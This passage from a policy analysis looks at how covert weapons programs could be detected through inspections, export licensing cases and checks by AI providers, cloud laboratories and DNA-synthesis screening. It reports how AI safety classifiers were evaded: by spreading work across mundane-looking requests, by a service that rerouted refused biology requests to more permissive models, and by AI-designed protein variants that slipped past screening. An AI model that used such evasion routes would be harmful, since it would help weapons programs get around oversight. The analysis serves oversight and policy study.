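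Even with imposed access, inspectors can struggle to tell civilian production from weapons production. The Security Council could override Iraq's objections to disclosure, but a vaccine plant would still look like a weapons plant. Allied inspectors had a similar problem in Germany after the First World War. They had to separate general machinery from weapons-making machinery in a country with about 7,000 factories, and many machines could do both jobs.

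Fears of espionage also persisted under imposed access. UNMOVIC lists these fears among the possible reasons for Iraq's concealment. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. UNMOVIC later insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectors.

### Inside an AI-assisted factory

Vaynman and Volpe left manufacturing methods out of their main test because these are not themselves weapons. But in a supplementary table they rate both industrial manufacturing and 3D printing as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Applying their theory to a factory that uses AI is therefore an extension, though a natural one.

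At the coatings company, AI could increase both inspectors' need for access and the risk to the company of granting it. If the same reactors and printers can make many products, inspectors can learn little about what they are used for by looking at them. Inspectors who once needed to see a room might now need the design files, the requests that chemists sent to an AI model and the instructions that the machines followed. Those records might be better evidence, but they could also contain the company's most valuable data, including the recipes for every product it sells.

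Inspectors could compare the records that digital machines keep with deliveries and sales. This would be far more precise than using the company's annual totals, and it would not require anyone to understand the design. But the managers control the machines and might keep a hidden production line out of the records, so inspectors would still need independent measurements.

Software might also let inspectors check a claim without seeing the data behind it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses this for treaties on AI. One option it describes is an AI system, trusted by both sides, that could examine secret information and report only a limited result. In a factory, such a system could read the design files and report whether they fitted the declared products. This would reduce the disclosure problem considerably, but only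 if both sides trusted the software, the company supplied all the files, and the system could recognize a weapon from its design.

### Looking for a weapon nobody has seen

That last condition is the hardest to meet if AI helps to invent new weapons. Scher and Thiergart briefly suggest that inspectors could monitor military production facilities to check that states were not developing especially powerful weapons, including new weapons of mass destruction. They rate this as highly feasible and estimate that it would take two to four years to prepare.

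Scher and Thiergart's rating, like the rest of their analysis, assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. That is a large assumption, and they themselves expect political will and the loss of privacy to be major barriers. They also point out that inspectors may struggle to monitor reliably for new weapons if nobody knows which ones are possible. The proposal covers military sites, but a covert program might use an ordinary company. Extending it to commercial industry would add thousands of sites and raise the trade-secret problem that helped defeat the biological protocol.

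Scher and Thiergart warn that advanced AI might compress decades of technical progress into months, so inspection methods designed for today's conditions could fail. AI could also help inspectors update their methods, but a country might still be slow to accept them. Iraq took about two years to accept the monitoring plan that the Security Council approved in October 1991, and installing the equipment took longer still. With a delay that long, a list of suspicious items could be out of date before the inspectors arrived.

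Inspectors can sometimes recognize a suspicious site without knowing what it makes. At Iraq's Al Hakam plant in 1991, the air defenses, hurried construction and poor business case suggested that the official purpose was false. Those clues would have been just as useful if the plant had been making an agent nobody had heard of. Inspectors looking for novel weapons could ask of any factory who buys its product, why it needs any unusual protection, and whether its workforce and equipment fit the business.

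These questions work best at a site built for weapons work. Like Al Dawrah, the coatings company has a real product, a sensible design and a good reason to exist. Inspectors there would have to trace two tonnes of an unfamiliar chemical through a plant that makes 2,000 tonnes of other things. They might learn more from the firms that sold the ingredients, as with Iraq's growth medium.

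## Export licensing and the trail of purchases

A covert program's suppliers may know more about it than an inspector can learn inside the plant. UN inspectors did not question the firm that had sold Iraq its growth medium until years after the delivery. Export licensing requires sellers to state what the item is, who wants it and what for before the goods leave. It covers goods, software and technical data that cross a border, so a program that buys everything at home needs no export license.

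### From control list to penalty

Suppose the coatings company must import the four tonnes of ingredients that its hidden line uses each year. The foreign supplier first checks its government's export control list. Small groups of states agree on most of these lists, such as the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods. During the Cold War, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used a committee called COCOM to keep a joint list of goods restricted for export to communist countries.

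If an ingredient is on the list, the supplier applies for a license and states the quantity, the buyer and the use. The buyer adds an end-user statement, a signed promise about how it will use the goods and whether it will resell them. Officials can compare the application with intelligence and earlier orders before deciding. The coatings company would write that it needs the chemical for coatings, and an order for four tonnes would look unremarkable for a company of its size.

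Some governments also ask the importing government to sign a certificate vouching for the buyer. Belgium did so in the 1980s, according to Zanders's *Proliferation Imhausen Rabta affair* (2018), a study that dates from 1990. Belgian diplomats checked the signature, but Belgium usually trusted any government it recognized until suspicions arose. The certificate gives little assurance if the government that signs it is running the weapons program.

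If the ingredient is unlisted, the supplier needs a license only under a catch-all control, which applies when the exporter knows or suspects that the ingredient will be used for weapons. Western governments adopted most of their catch-all rules in the 1990s. Under US law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. The government can also impose a license requirement by notifying the exporter. *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*, a note by the law firm Paul Weiss, describes the "is informed" letters that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses most US dual-use exports, uses to tell a company that it now needs a license for certain items or customers. These letters work only if officials already have a reason to worry.

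Customs officers then compare the shipment with its papers, but they open very few containers. In the late 1980s, Belgian customs physically checked no more than 2 percent of shipments. Many chemicals also have several trade names that are not on the control list. A Belgian economics minister once wrote in a letter that the initials of a mustard-gas ingredient stood for a different chemical, which was not on the list.

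An end-use check is a visit to the buyer, before or after delivery, to see whether the item is where the license says and whether the buyer is using it as promised. BIS handled close to 40,000 license applications a year and in 2023 made about 1,500 end-use checks in some 60 countries, or roughly four checks for every 100 applications. It had about a dozen officers stationed abroad and fewer than 200 criminal investigators. An inspector visiting the coatings company would find a real coatings plant with the right drums in the storeroom.

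Small odds add up over many purchases. If a program places 30 orders that each need a license, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of a check, the chance of at least one check is

1 − 0.96^30 = 71 percent.

If the visiting officer sees through the cover story one time in five, the program's chance of being caught falls to 21 percent. A program that prints most of its parts, or that uses AI to find a process with fewer special inputs, might place only three such orders, and its chance of being caught would then be about 2 percent.

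The last step is the penalty, which can be a fine, a ban on exporting or prison. How well it deters depends on the details of the law. In Belgium in the 1980s, officials could not refuse a license to someone convicted of arms trafficking.

### Machine tools for Soviet submarines

The Toshiba case shows what happens when officials believe a false export license application. In April 1981 a Soviet trade organization bought four huge milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, to shape propellers up to 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and harder to track. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the machines cost $17.4 million and could cut along nine axes at once. COCOM's rules banned selling machine tools with three or more axes to the Soviet bloc. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls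 and software.

Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant. Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its controls were for the simpler two-axis model. In August 1981 the Japanese ministry certified that the machines needed no license, and Toshiba Machine shipped them between December 1982 and June 1983, according to a timeline in TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies*. The company also sold four five-axis machines, which it described as drilling machines.

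In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the Tokyo District Court judges wrote that ministry officials "assume that truth is written in all the application forms," except in special cases. Consultants at Nomos Corporation also described a system that relied largely on trust. In early 1987 the ministry had 40 people for export licensing and strategic trade. The application was consistent on paper, so more staff would have helped only if some of them had gone to look at a machine.

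Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for the small trading company that brokered the sale, exposed it in a letter to COCOM's chairman in December 1985. King's College London also gives a second, compatible account, in which the US Defense Department worked out that the sale had happened after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

Even then, Japan took more than a year to accept the charge. In March 1986 the ministry reported that it had no clear grounds for suspicion. The people involved had agreed to destroy documents and send the ministry a false report. The United States raised the matter again that December, and Japan rejected the complaint based on information from Toshiba, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal. Japan admitted the violation in mid-1987, almost six years after the false certificate.

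By then the three-year limitation period had run out for the first four machines, so prosecutors based their case on replacement parts and software that the company had sent in 1984. The court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen and gave two managers suspended sentences of ten months and a year. A one-year ban on exports to communist countries cost the company far more, an estimated total of over $100 million.

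Nobody knows how much damage the sale did. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, while the Tokyo court found no proof that the deal had interfered with international peace. Japan nevertheless increased its licensing staff from 40 to 103 within about a year, lengthened the limitation period to five years and made attempted violations a crime.

### Two factories with one name

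In the mid-1980s, Imhausen-Chemie, a struggling West German chemical company, supplied the production system for Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta. It also built a factory in Hong Kong, and both projects were named "Pharma 150," so suppliers could ship equipment ostensibly meant for a real pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. Salzgitter, a state-owned engineering company, admitted that it had provided plans but said it thought the plant was for Hong Kong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Police Raid Firms Tied to Libya Plant*. A manager quoted in the same report said that both firms had known exactly what they were building.

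From August 1984 West Germany required a license to export equipment suited to making highly toxic chemicals, and from that November officials had to refer any such application for Libya to the federal government. The paperwork was a bigger gap than the law, because it gave the destination as Hong Kong rather than Libya. Some of the freight went through Antwerp, where a trader allegedly falsified the documents. Belgium did not then require a license for sensitive chemicals only passing through, and it accepted "Destination sea" as an entry on transit papers.

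The licensing office lacked the staff and expertise to notice. Zanders reports that about 80 people had to review some 80,000 applications a year, or four to five each per working day, and that few had the technical knowledge to judge them.

Intelligence agencies repeatedly noticed warning signs. In March 1989 the US senator Jesse Helms published *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms 1989), a condensed version of the German government's own chronology. He counted 24 reports from West Germany's foreign intelligence service since April 1980, at least five from West German embassies and one from customs. By July 1985 at the latest, the embassy in Moscow had named Imhausen and the Hong Kong project and reported the suspicion that the plant was for Libya.

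These reports were less convincing at the time than they look when listed together. For years German intelligence placed the plant at two other Libyan sites. It first mentioned Rabta in June 1987, and in 1988 it withdrew its claim about one of the other sites. Even the good reports led to no action until American newspapers covered the affair in January 1989. German finance authorities then investigated Imhausen and cleared it. About a week later, government sources said they had evidence that the American allegations were "not groundless," according to the Los Angeles Times article *W. Germans Confirm They Helped Libya*. The first inquiry is a warning that audits can fail when the exporter has prepared its papers for them.

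Imhausen's former head received a five-year sentence in 1990. The following year, a court sentenced three of his staff to between 10 and 16 months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. By March 1990, US military intelligence thought Rabta might already have made 30 tons of mustard gas.

### Iraq's mustard-gas ingredient

Iraq bought its main mustard-gas ingredient legally at first. In 1983 Phillips Petroleum sold Iraq a large quantity from Belgium. A company representative later told a Belgian parliamentary committee that Phillips had been unaware of Iraq's intentions, and the government confirmed that the sale broke no law. Belgium began requiring a license for the chemical in June 1984, about three months after UN experts confirmed that Iraq was using mustard gas against Iran.

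Once the chemical was on the lists, Iraq turned to smaller traders. Dutch investigators raided one in Arnhem and seized documents proving it had shipped listed chemicals to Iraq. The trader was fined 100,000 guilders.

In the United States, customs agents accused Alcolac, a Baltimore company, of illegally shipping hundreds of tons of the same ingredient, most likely to Iraq and Iran, Time reported. The company agreed to plead guilty. Unusually, suspicion in this case began with paperwork. Alcolac's records attracted attention because they were vague about where the chemicals were going, according to JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*. But two shipments arranged by an Iranian diplomat, 90 tons in all, had already gone through.

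In 2005, more than 20 years after Iraq began using the gas, a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, a trader who had supplied the ingredient, of complicity in war crimes.

### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

The network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had parts made in places that did not require export licenses for them. Khan had worked for a Dutch subcontractor to a European uranium enrichment company and left for Pakistan in 1975 with knowledge of the company's centrifuge designs. Pakistan then bought components from European firms. Many were not on any export control list because the lists named complete centrifuges but not the ordinary-looking parts inside them. In 1978, for example, a British factory sold Pakistan electrical inverters that can drive centrifuges, and Britain restricted such inverters only after the sale became public.

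Starting in the late 1980s, Khan and his partners sold the technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya wanted about 10,000 centrifuges. The network's manager in Dubai ordered some of the parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, a new company in Malaysia. Scomi made 14 kinds of aluminum components under a contract worth about $3.5 million and shipped them to Dubai in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003.

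The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted this. A Swiss engineer from the network had supervised the work and taken the drawings with him when he left. The company's claim is plausible, because a machinist who receives a drawing of a tube with tight tolerances cannot tell what machine the tube is for. It is also hard to test, since a company that did suspect something would give the same answer. In 2009 the US State Department announced sanctions on the parent company's chief executive, who contested them.

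Malaysia had no general licensing law for dual-use goods until 2010, so the company did not have to apply for a license or misstate what the parts were for. American and British intelligence had infiltrated the network some time earlier. In October 2003 officials diverted a German-owned ship to an Italian port and found crates of the Malaysian parts on their way to Libya. Libya, which had been buying from the network for about six years, gave up its weapons programs two months later.

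### Design software under another name

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software for designing computer chips. In February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a license for US goods. Officials believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day.

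The sales continued under the name "Central South CAD Center," which staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew was an alias for the university. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive." The subsidiary's staff installed hardware on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's website. Cadence admitted at least 59 illegal exports through September 2020, or nearly one a month, according to the Justice Department's July 2025 press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

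Cadence did not report its own violations, and the Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how the investigation began. The penalties came ten years after the first violation and totaled roughly three times the $45 million value of the exports.

The downloads matter most for AI-era design. Paul Weiss notes that three of the violations happened because gaps in Cadence's systems let listed organizations download software. Customs officers had no shipment to inspect, and the only checkpoint was a customer account on the seller's server.

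### Western parts in Russian and Iranian drones

Licensing is least effective at controlling ordinary components. Russia and Iran build drones openly but hide how they buy the parts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, investigators took apart drones and missiles that Ukrainian forces had shot down or recovered. A chip usually carries its maker's mark and often a code for the production batch. The maker can look up which distributor bought the batch, and the distributor can name its customer. Investigators can follow the sales this way until they reach a company that does not answer, often a small trading company in Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

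The Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems in 2022 and found about 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most of them from US companies. US export controls covered only about 80 of these kinds. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in Iranian drones used in Ukraine, and over four-fifths of those manufacturers were American. Ukrainian intelligence removed 52 components from one Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone, and 40 of them appeared to come from 13 US companies.

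These marks do not show that the manufacturers broke the law. Most of the chips also go into cars, washing machines and hobby aircraft, so governments had seen no reason to list them. Manufacturers sell them in the millions through distributors, and a distributor's customer can resell them without telling anyone. A buyer who needs a few thousand dollars' worth is too small to stand out. Counterfeit and secondhand chips make the purchases even harder to trace.

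Western governments responded with a common list of about 50 customs codes for the goods that Russia's arms makers most need, and now restrict even ordinary chips in those categories if they are bound for Russia. The list helps honest distributors know which orders to question. The restrictions have raised prices and caused delays more than they have stopped supply, because the goods reach Russia through countries that do not apply them. Tracing identifies the trading companies, which governments can then sanction, but only after someone has used the weapon.

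### Where the cases began

People often credit licensing with detecting weapons programs. The best-known cases give that claim little support.

| Case | What the paperwork said | What exposed it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | Two-axis machines for a civilian plant | An insider's letter and US intelligence | Almost 6 years from false certificate to admission |
| Rabta | Pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong | German and US intelligence | Almost 9 years from first warning to admission |
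| Alcolac | Vague destinations | Customs agents who read the records | About 2 years |
| Khan's sales to Libya | Parts for the oil and gas industry | Intelligence and a seized cargo | About 6 years |
| Cadence | A customer's alias | Not public | 10 years from first sale to guilty plea |
| Drone components | Often no license needed | Wreckage | Often a year or more after the sale |

Four of the six cases began with a tip, intelligence or captured hardware. One began with export records, and the origin of the other is unknown. None is known to have begun with a licensing officer becoming suspicious of an application. In at least two, the Toshiba and Rabta cases, officials had a specific warning and set it aside after the exporter denied it.

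A count of known cases is biased against licensing, because a refused application seldom becomes a scandal. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that 100 covert buyers approach foreign suppliers, licensing stops 60, and intelligence later exposes 10 of the other 40. A historian who studied only those 10 cases would find that licensing had stopped none of them.

Some attempted purchases have been stopped. Around 1989 Iran tried to buy a pesticide plant from the Dutch subsidiary of a British company. The plant was to process a key ingredient for the nerve agent VX, which aroused suspicion. The United States lobbied its Australia Group partners, and the Dutch government blocked the sale after receiving a guarantee of confidentiality. Swiss and Italian firms that Iran approached next also withdrew. Zanders considers such quiet diplomacy far more effective than the widely publicized prosecutions.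 Licensing gave the Dutch government a legal way to act, although the warning seems to have come largely from the United States.

### False papers as evidence

A better argument for licensing than detection is that it makes a dishonest exporter lie in writing, and prosecutors can later use the lie to convict the exporter. The Tokyo court treated the false two-axis description as strong evidence that Toshiba Machine's managers had known from the start that the sale was illegal. In Belgium, prosecutors could not charge two men over the Rabta shipments themselves, because the transit had needed no license, but police could still arrest them for fraud and forgery.

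More recent prosecutions follow the same pattern. A Pennsylvania man who sent laboratory equipment to Syria pleaded guilty after he and his partners prepared invoices that mislabeled the goods and hid the buyer, according to ICE's *Pennsylvania man pleads guilty to conspiracy to illegally export restricted laboratory equipment*. The Justice Department's *California Based Company, Company President Plead Guilty* describes a similar case, in which a company filed misleading papers to send chemicals to a Chinese firm with military ties.

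Such records also help governments act on intelligence. The CIA's article on Toshiba describes a US defense official who wanted the agency to report only what it could prove in court. Spies often cannot meet that standard without revealing their sources, but a prosecutor can show a judge a signed license application.

The argument has limits. The deadline for prosecution can pass, as it did for the first Toshiba sale, and conspirators can destroy their copies of the records. Some sales also involve no form on which anyone could lie, including Phillips's sale of the ingredient to Iraq and most sales of drone parts. For unlisted goods, the catch-all rule requires prosecutors to prove what the exporter knew, usually by finding an email as careless as the one from Cadence's head of sales. A supplier that honestly believed the coatings company's order was for coatings would not have written such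 an email. The coatings company's end-user statement would be false, but no one would know that without discovering the hidden line.

### Licensing a service

Advanced chips raise a further problem, because a customer can use them without owning them. A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip can rent one in a data center in Malaysia and send its work over the internet. Earlier US rules partly addressed this. Under a January 2026 policy for chip sales to China, importers had to screen their customers and keep banned organizations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

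A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to ship advanced chips to any data center worldwide if the exporter knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center starts serving such customers after delivery, its operator needs a license, and operators already serving them have 90 days to obtain one. Computing for online shopping and social media recommendations is exempt.

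BIS's legal authority still rests on a physical object, the chip, which it licenses on the condition that the service the chip provides meets certain terms. This method suits large data centers, which are few, expensive and dependent on American technology. It also makes operators responsible for knowing who their customers are and who owns them, much as banks must.

The rule is a weak way to find covert weapons work. BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction among its concerns, but the test is where the customer has its headquarters, and an operator does not have to find out what the customer is computing. The threshold is also very high for design work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed that also accounts for arithmetic precision. Nvidia's H100, a chip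 from 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them, enough to train a capable model. The software behind the 2021 toxicity experiment needed nowhere near that much computing power, and a company that runs an existing open-weight model may need only a handful of chips.

The rule would cover the coatings company only if it had a parent in one of the named countries and rented hundreds of chips. Slowing an adversary's development of powerful models may still reduce the help covert programs get in future, but that is a different aim from detecting them.

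### What is left when designs are files

Export law has covered designs for decades. The items in the Toshiba prosecution included computer programs and manuals worth 739,000 yen, a tiny fraction of the price of the machines they improved. An employee of another company carried them to Moscow without knowing what they were for. Emailing a controlled design abroad is legally an export, just as mailing a drawing is.

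Export controls are much harder to enforce on files than on physical goods, because a file doesn't pass through customs and the sender keeps the original. Khan's network had already digitized much of its knowledge, and investigators later found weapon designs on computers in Switzerland. Authorities can permanently stop a shipment of centrifuge parts by seizing it, but they can't be sure they have found every copy of a file.

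The US government has issued and then withdrawn export controls on chip-design software and AI models. In May 2025 BIS told the main makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for many sales to China, but it withdrew the requirement in July. A January 2025 rule created a control category for the files that make up an advanced AI model. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category and most of the rule's other provisions. Regardless of that rule, information that anyone can download is generally outside US export controls, so open-weight models can largely be exported freely.

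AI also makes some transfers unnecessary. Toshiba's customers had to get their software from abroad. If a company's own chemists can produce an equivalent design with a model on their own computers, no design crosses a border, so there is no export to license. The earlier purchase of the model or the chips may have needed approval, but it would have looked like any other company's purchase.

Licensing therefore remains useful mainly for physical goods that are hard to replace and have few sellers: certain chemical ingredients, corrosion-resistant equipment, high-precision machine tools, enrichment components, the best 3D printers and the most advanced chips. Sellers of these goods have records of their customers, and analysts can search those records for odd patterns even when no single order looks suspicious.

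A longer control list would not necessarily help. If West Germany's 80 reviewers had received twice as many applications, they would have had half as much time for each, and nearly all the extra applications would have come from honest companies. Lists work better when they are short enough that officials have time to question what applicants tell them.

At the coatings company, licensing would probably apply only if the hidden line needed a listed ingredient from abroad. The company's managers would then have to sign a false statement, and a supplier would hold a copy. If AI found a route that used unlisted or domestic ingredients, no licensing officer would see an application. The design files could still pass through a company that could inspect them, such as an AI provider or a laboratory that takes orders online.

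## Checks by AI services, laboratories and machine makers

If the coatings company's chemists put their questions to an AI model on someone else's servers, an outside company can see part of the design stage, which otherwise leaves few traces. The provider may hold a record of what the chemists asked, what they tried and what went wrong. Laboratories that take orders online, companies that make DNA and makers of 3D printers can also see part of a customer's work before there is a product to inspect. Unlike arms inspectors, these companies mostly check whether customers follow company rules, and they usually decide for themselves what to do about those who don't.

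### How AI providers check their customers

Identity checks are strictest for biology. OpenAI requires organizations that want fewer restrictions on biology research to prove who they are and to describe a purpose that fits their institution's mission. For its life-sciences program, it also checks a government ID. Anthropic does not serve customers in China or Russia. It is working with the US government on a program that gives verified life scientists access to its most capable models.

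Such checks can expose an invented laboratory or a stolen identity. They would do little against the coatings company, which has a registered address, real chemists and an ordinary reason to ask about chemicals.

Providers also screen conversations, mostly with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to recognize dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this screening for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models. When the classifier detects a biology request it is meant to catch, the system hands the request to a less capable model. The customer notices the switch, and so is often the first person to learn that the request was flagged.

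Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut the number of switches by about 85 percent. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so most professional drug developers cannot use the model for their work.

An alarm from such a broad filter is weak evidence of a weapons program, because a toxicologist testing a new pesticide would also trigger it. The filter's main purpose is to withhold help, which doesn't require identifying who is guilty.

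Narrower filters raise fewer false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system for blocking weapons misuse refused 0.38 percent of requests in real traffic and increased computing costs by 23 percent. Its replacement refuses 0.05 percent. Anthropic saves computing power by screening every exchange with a lightweight classifier and sending only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier.

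A low refusal rate shows that the filter rarely blocks honest customers, but not how much weapons work gets through. The provider cannot simply count its misses, because a request that gets past the filter looks like all the others. One malware case gives some indication of what may be missed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when no single request revealed the purpose.

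Providers can respond to that weakness by judging the account as well as the request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model might therefore refuse a flagged user's question but answer the same question from an unflagged user.

### What account investigations have found

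Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes 11 weapons-related investigations between December 2025 and August 2026, six concerning conventional weapons and five concerning biology.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers for three missile and rocket programs, one of which aimed at a range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Few outsiders learn of a failed test that quickly. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that worked without Claude.

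In another case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for European goods that intermediaries in China and Hong Kong could supply. Emails to suppliers described the buyer as part of an unnamed research organization, but the manager's briefings for a director openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. An exporter or licensing officer would have seen only the emails, while Anthropic could see both. Anthropic still found the case hard to detect because each request looked mundane by itself.

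In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes a painful and sometimes lasting illness, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The work might also have helped vaccine research, but it was planned for a military institute, so Anthropic's staff looked further. They found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not operate. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions.

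Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and other AI companies what it had found. The service's operator regained access within days, then changed the service so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

The classifier did little to stop a researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national research program and asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts' work on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The company banned the researcher's accounts because the researcher had used Claude in a country it does not serve.

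In all five biology cases, the users had evaded Anthropic's geographic limits, which made them easier to notice and gave Anthropic a simple reason to ban them. A coatings company with a paid account in its own name, in a country Anthropic serves, would not stand out in that way.

Most scientists with ties to a hostile government also do ordinary science. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were civilian, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

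AI services also ban some users by mistake. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. Users appealed 398,000 of those bans and won 42,000 of the appeals, or about 11 percent. The error rate for all bans could be higher or lower than 11 percent, because most banned users never appealed, and someone with many throwaway accounts has little reason to.

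### When a provider tells the authorities

Banning an account protects the provider's own service, but the customer can continue elsewhere unless someone else hears about it. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." That standard suits a person about to attack someone, but a covert program may spend years on development, and the harm is hard to call imminent on any given day of that work.

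In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar after its systems flagged possible violent activity, but it did not contact the police. Eight months later, according to Canadian police, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg reported the ban in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The case shows that an AI company can detect a possible threat without telling the authorities, though it did not involve a weapons program.

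The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT for help making such weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, and no law required it to. Many of these users were probably curious or testing the system, so reporting all of them would have given the police a long list with few real suspects.

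OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the newspaper's reporting. Some employees wanted to refer more cases, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. Business customers also want privacy to protect their trade secrets.

Some services promise not to keep customers' content. Anthropic found that this makes misuse harder to investigate, and now argues that safe access to advanced biology tools requires retaining some data as well as verifying users.

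### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory can run experiments for a customer, much as an AI provider does design work for one. The customer of a cloud laboratory submits instructions through a website, robots carry them out, and the laboratory sends back the results. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. The OPCW working group on AI cites a RAND study that identified 15 organizations offering cloud laboratories.

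The working group warned in its March 2026 report that purchase records may show only part of this work. Suppose a cloud laboratory orders 20 kilograms of an ingredient each year for 200 customers, and one of them, a covert program, uses 200 grams, or 1 percent. The supplier sees a normal order from a known laboratory, and no one ships the ingredient to the covert program.

The laboratory itself is much better placed to check its customers. Its machines can record every instruction and every gram they dispense, so it could calculate a material balance for each customer that would be far more precise than one for a whole chemical plant. The working group therefore stresses controls inside the digital service, including checks on who has access and records of what they asked the machines to do.

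The working group also recommended that the OPCW develop a list of warning signs, which would help national authorities recognize misuse of AI. It proposed four to start with:

- Someone tries to design, obtain or make a scheduled or highly toxic chemical without a legitimate reason.
- A customer's requests follow an unusual pattern, such as repeated or increasingly risky questions.
- Someone uses an anonymous connection for sensitive work.
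- A customer rapidly develops new chemical ingredients or intermediates that have no clear commercial or research purpose.

Developing new ingredients without a clear purpose is the most useful of these signs for detecting unlisted chemicals, because it does not depend on anyone having named the chemical in advance. It is also the hardest to judge, because drug companies routinely develop new intermediates and seldom tell a contractor why. An anonymous connection can also have an innocent explanation, such as hiding a product idea from competitors.

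The working group did not estimate how often each sign would lead to a false alarm. It suggested holding workshops to develop the list of signs and updating it as AI changes. National authorities would use the signs, but AI companies and laboratories hold most of the records, so the plan depends on cooperation that is not yet routine. The group found that some vendors of AI tools for planning chemical synthesis do little or nothing to verify their users. It recommended that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of vendors and explain the risks to them.

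The coatings company could use a cloud laboratory for some of the trial batches that might otherwise alert its workers. The laboratory could not easily replace the hidden production line, because cloud laboratories are built for experiments and making two tonnes a year requires a factory. Even perfect laboratory records would therefore cover only the development stage, although that might be early enough for a useful warning.

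### Screening orders for DNA

Biological work often depends on gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA from a sequence that the customer sends as a file. The DNA can carry instructions that a living cell uses to make a protein. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

Many companies that make DNA to order first use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff review the order and the customer. They may ask what the DNA is for and can refuse to make it. Whether anyone outside the company learns of the match depends on the company and the country.

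AI can weaken nucleic acid screening because it can design a protein that differs from a known dangerous one but might do the same thing. The main test of that risk is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tested four commercial screening systems against them, according to *Study*, an article by the German news site Heise. They worked on computers and did not make the proteins.

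Thousands of variants got past the original software. The researchers and the screening companies then developed an update, and in a second trial the software caught 97 percent of the variants that seemed most dangerous, GlobalSpec reported. The improvement was large, but the two results are not directly comparable because the 97 percent covers only those variants. It is also unclear how many of them would work as real proteins, so some of those caught and some of those missed might be harmless.

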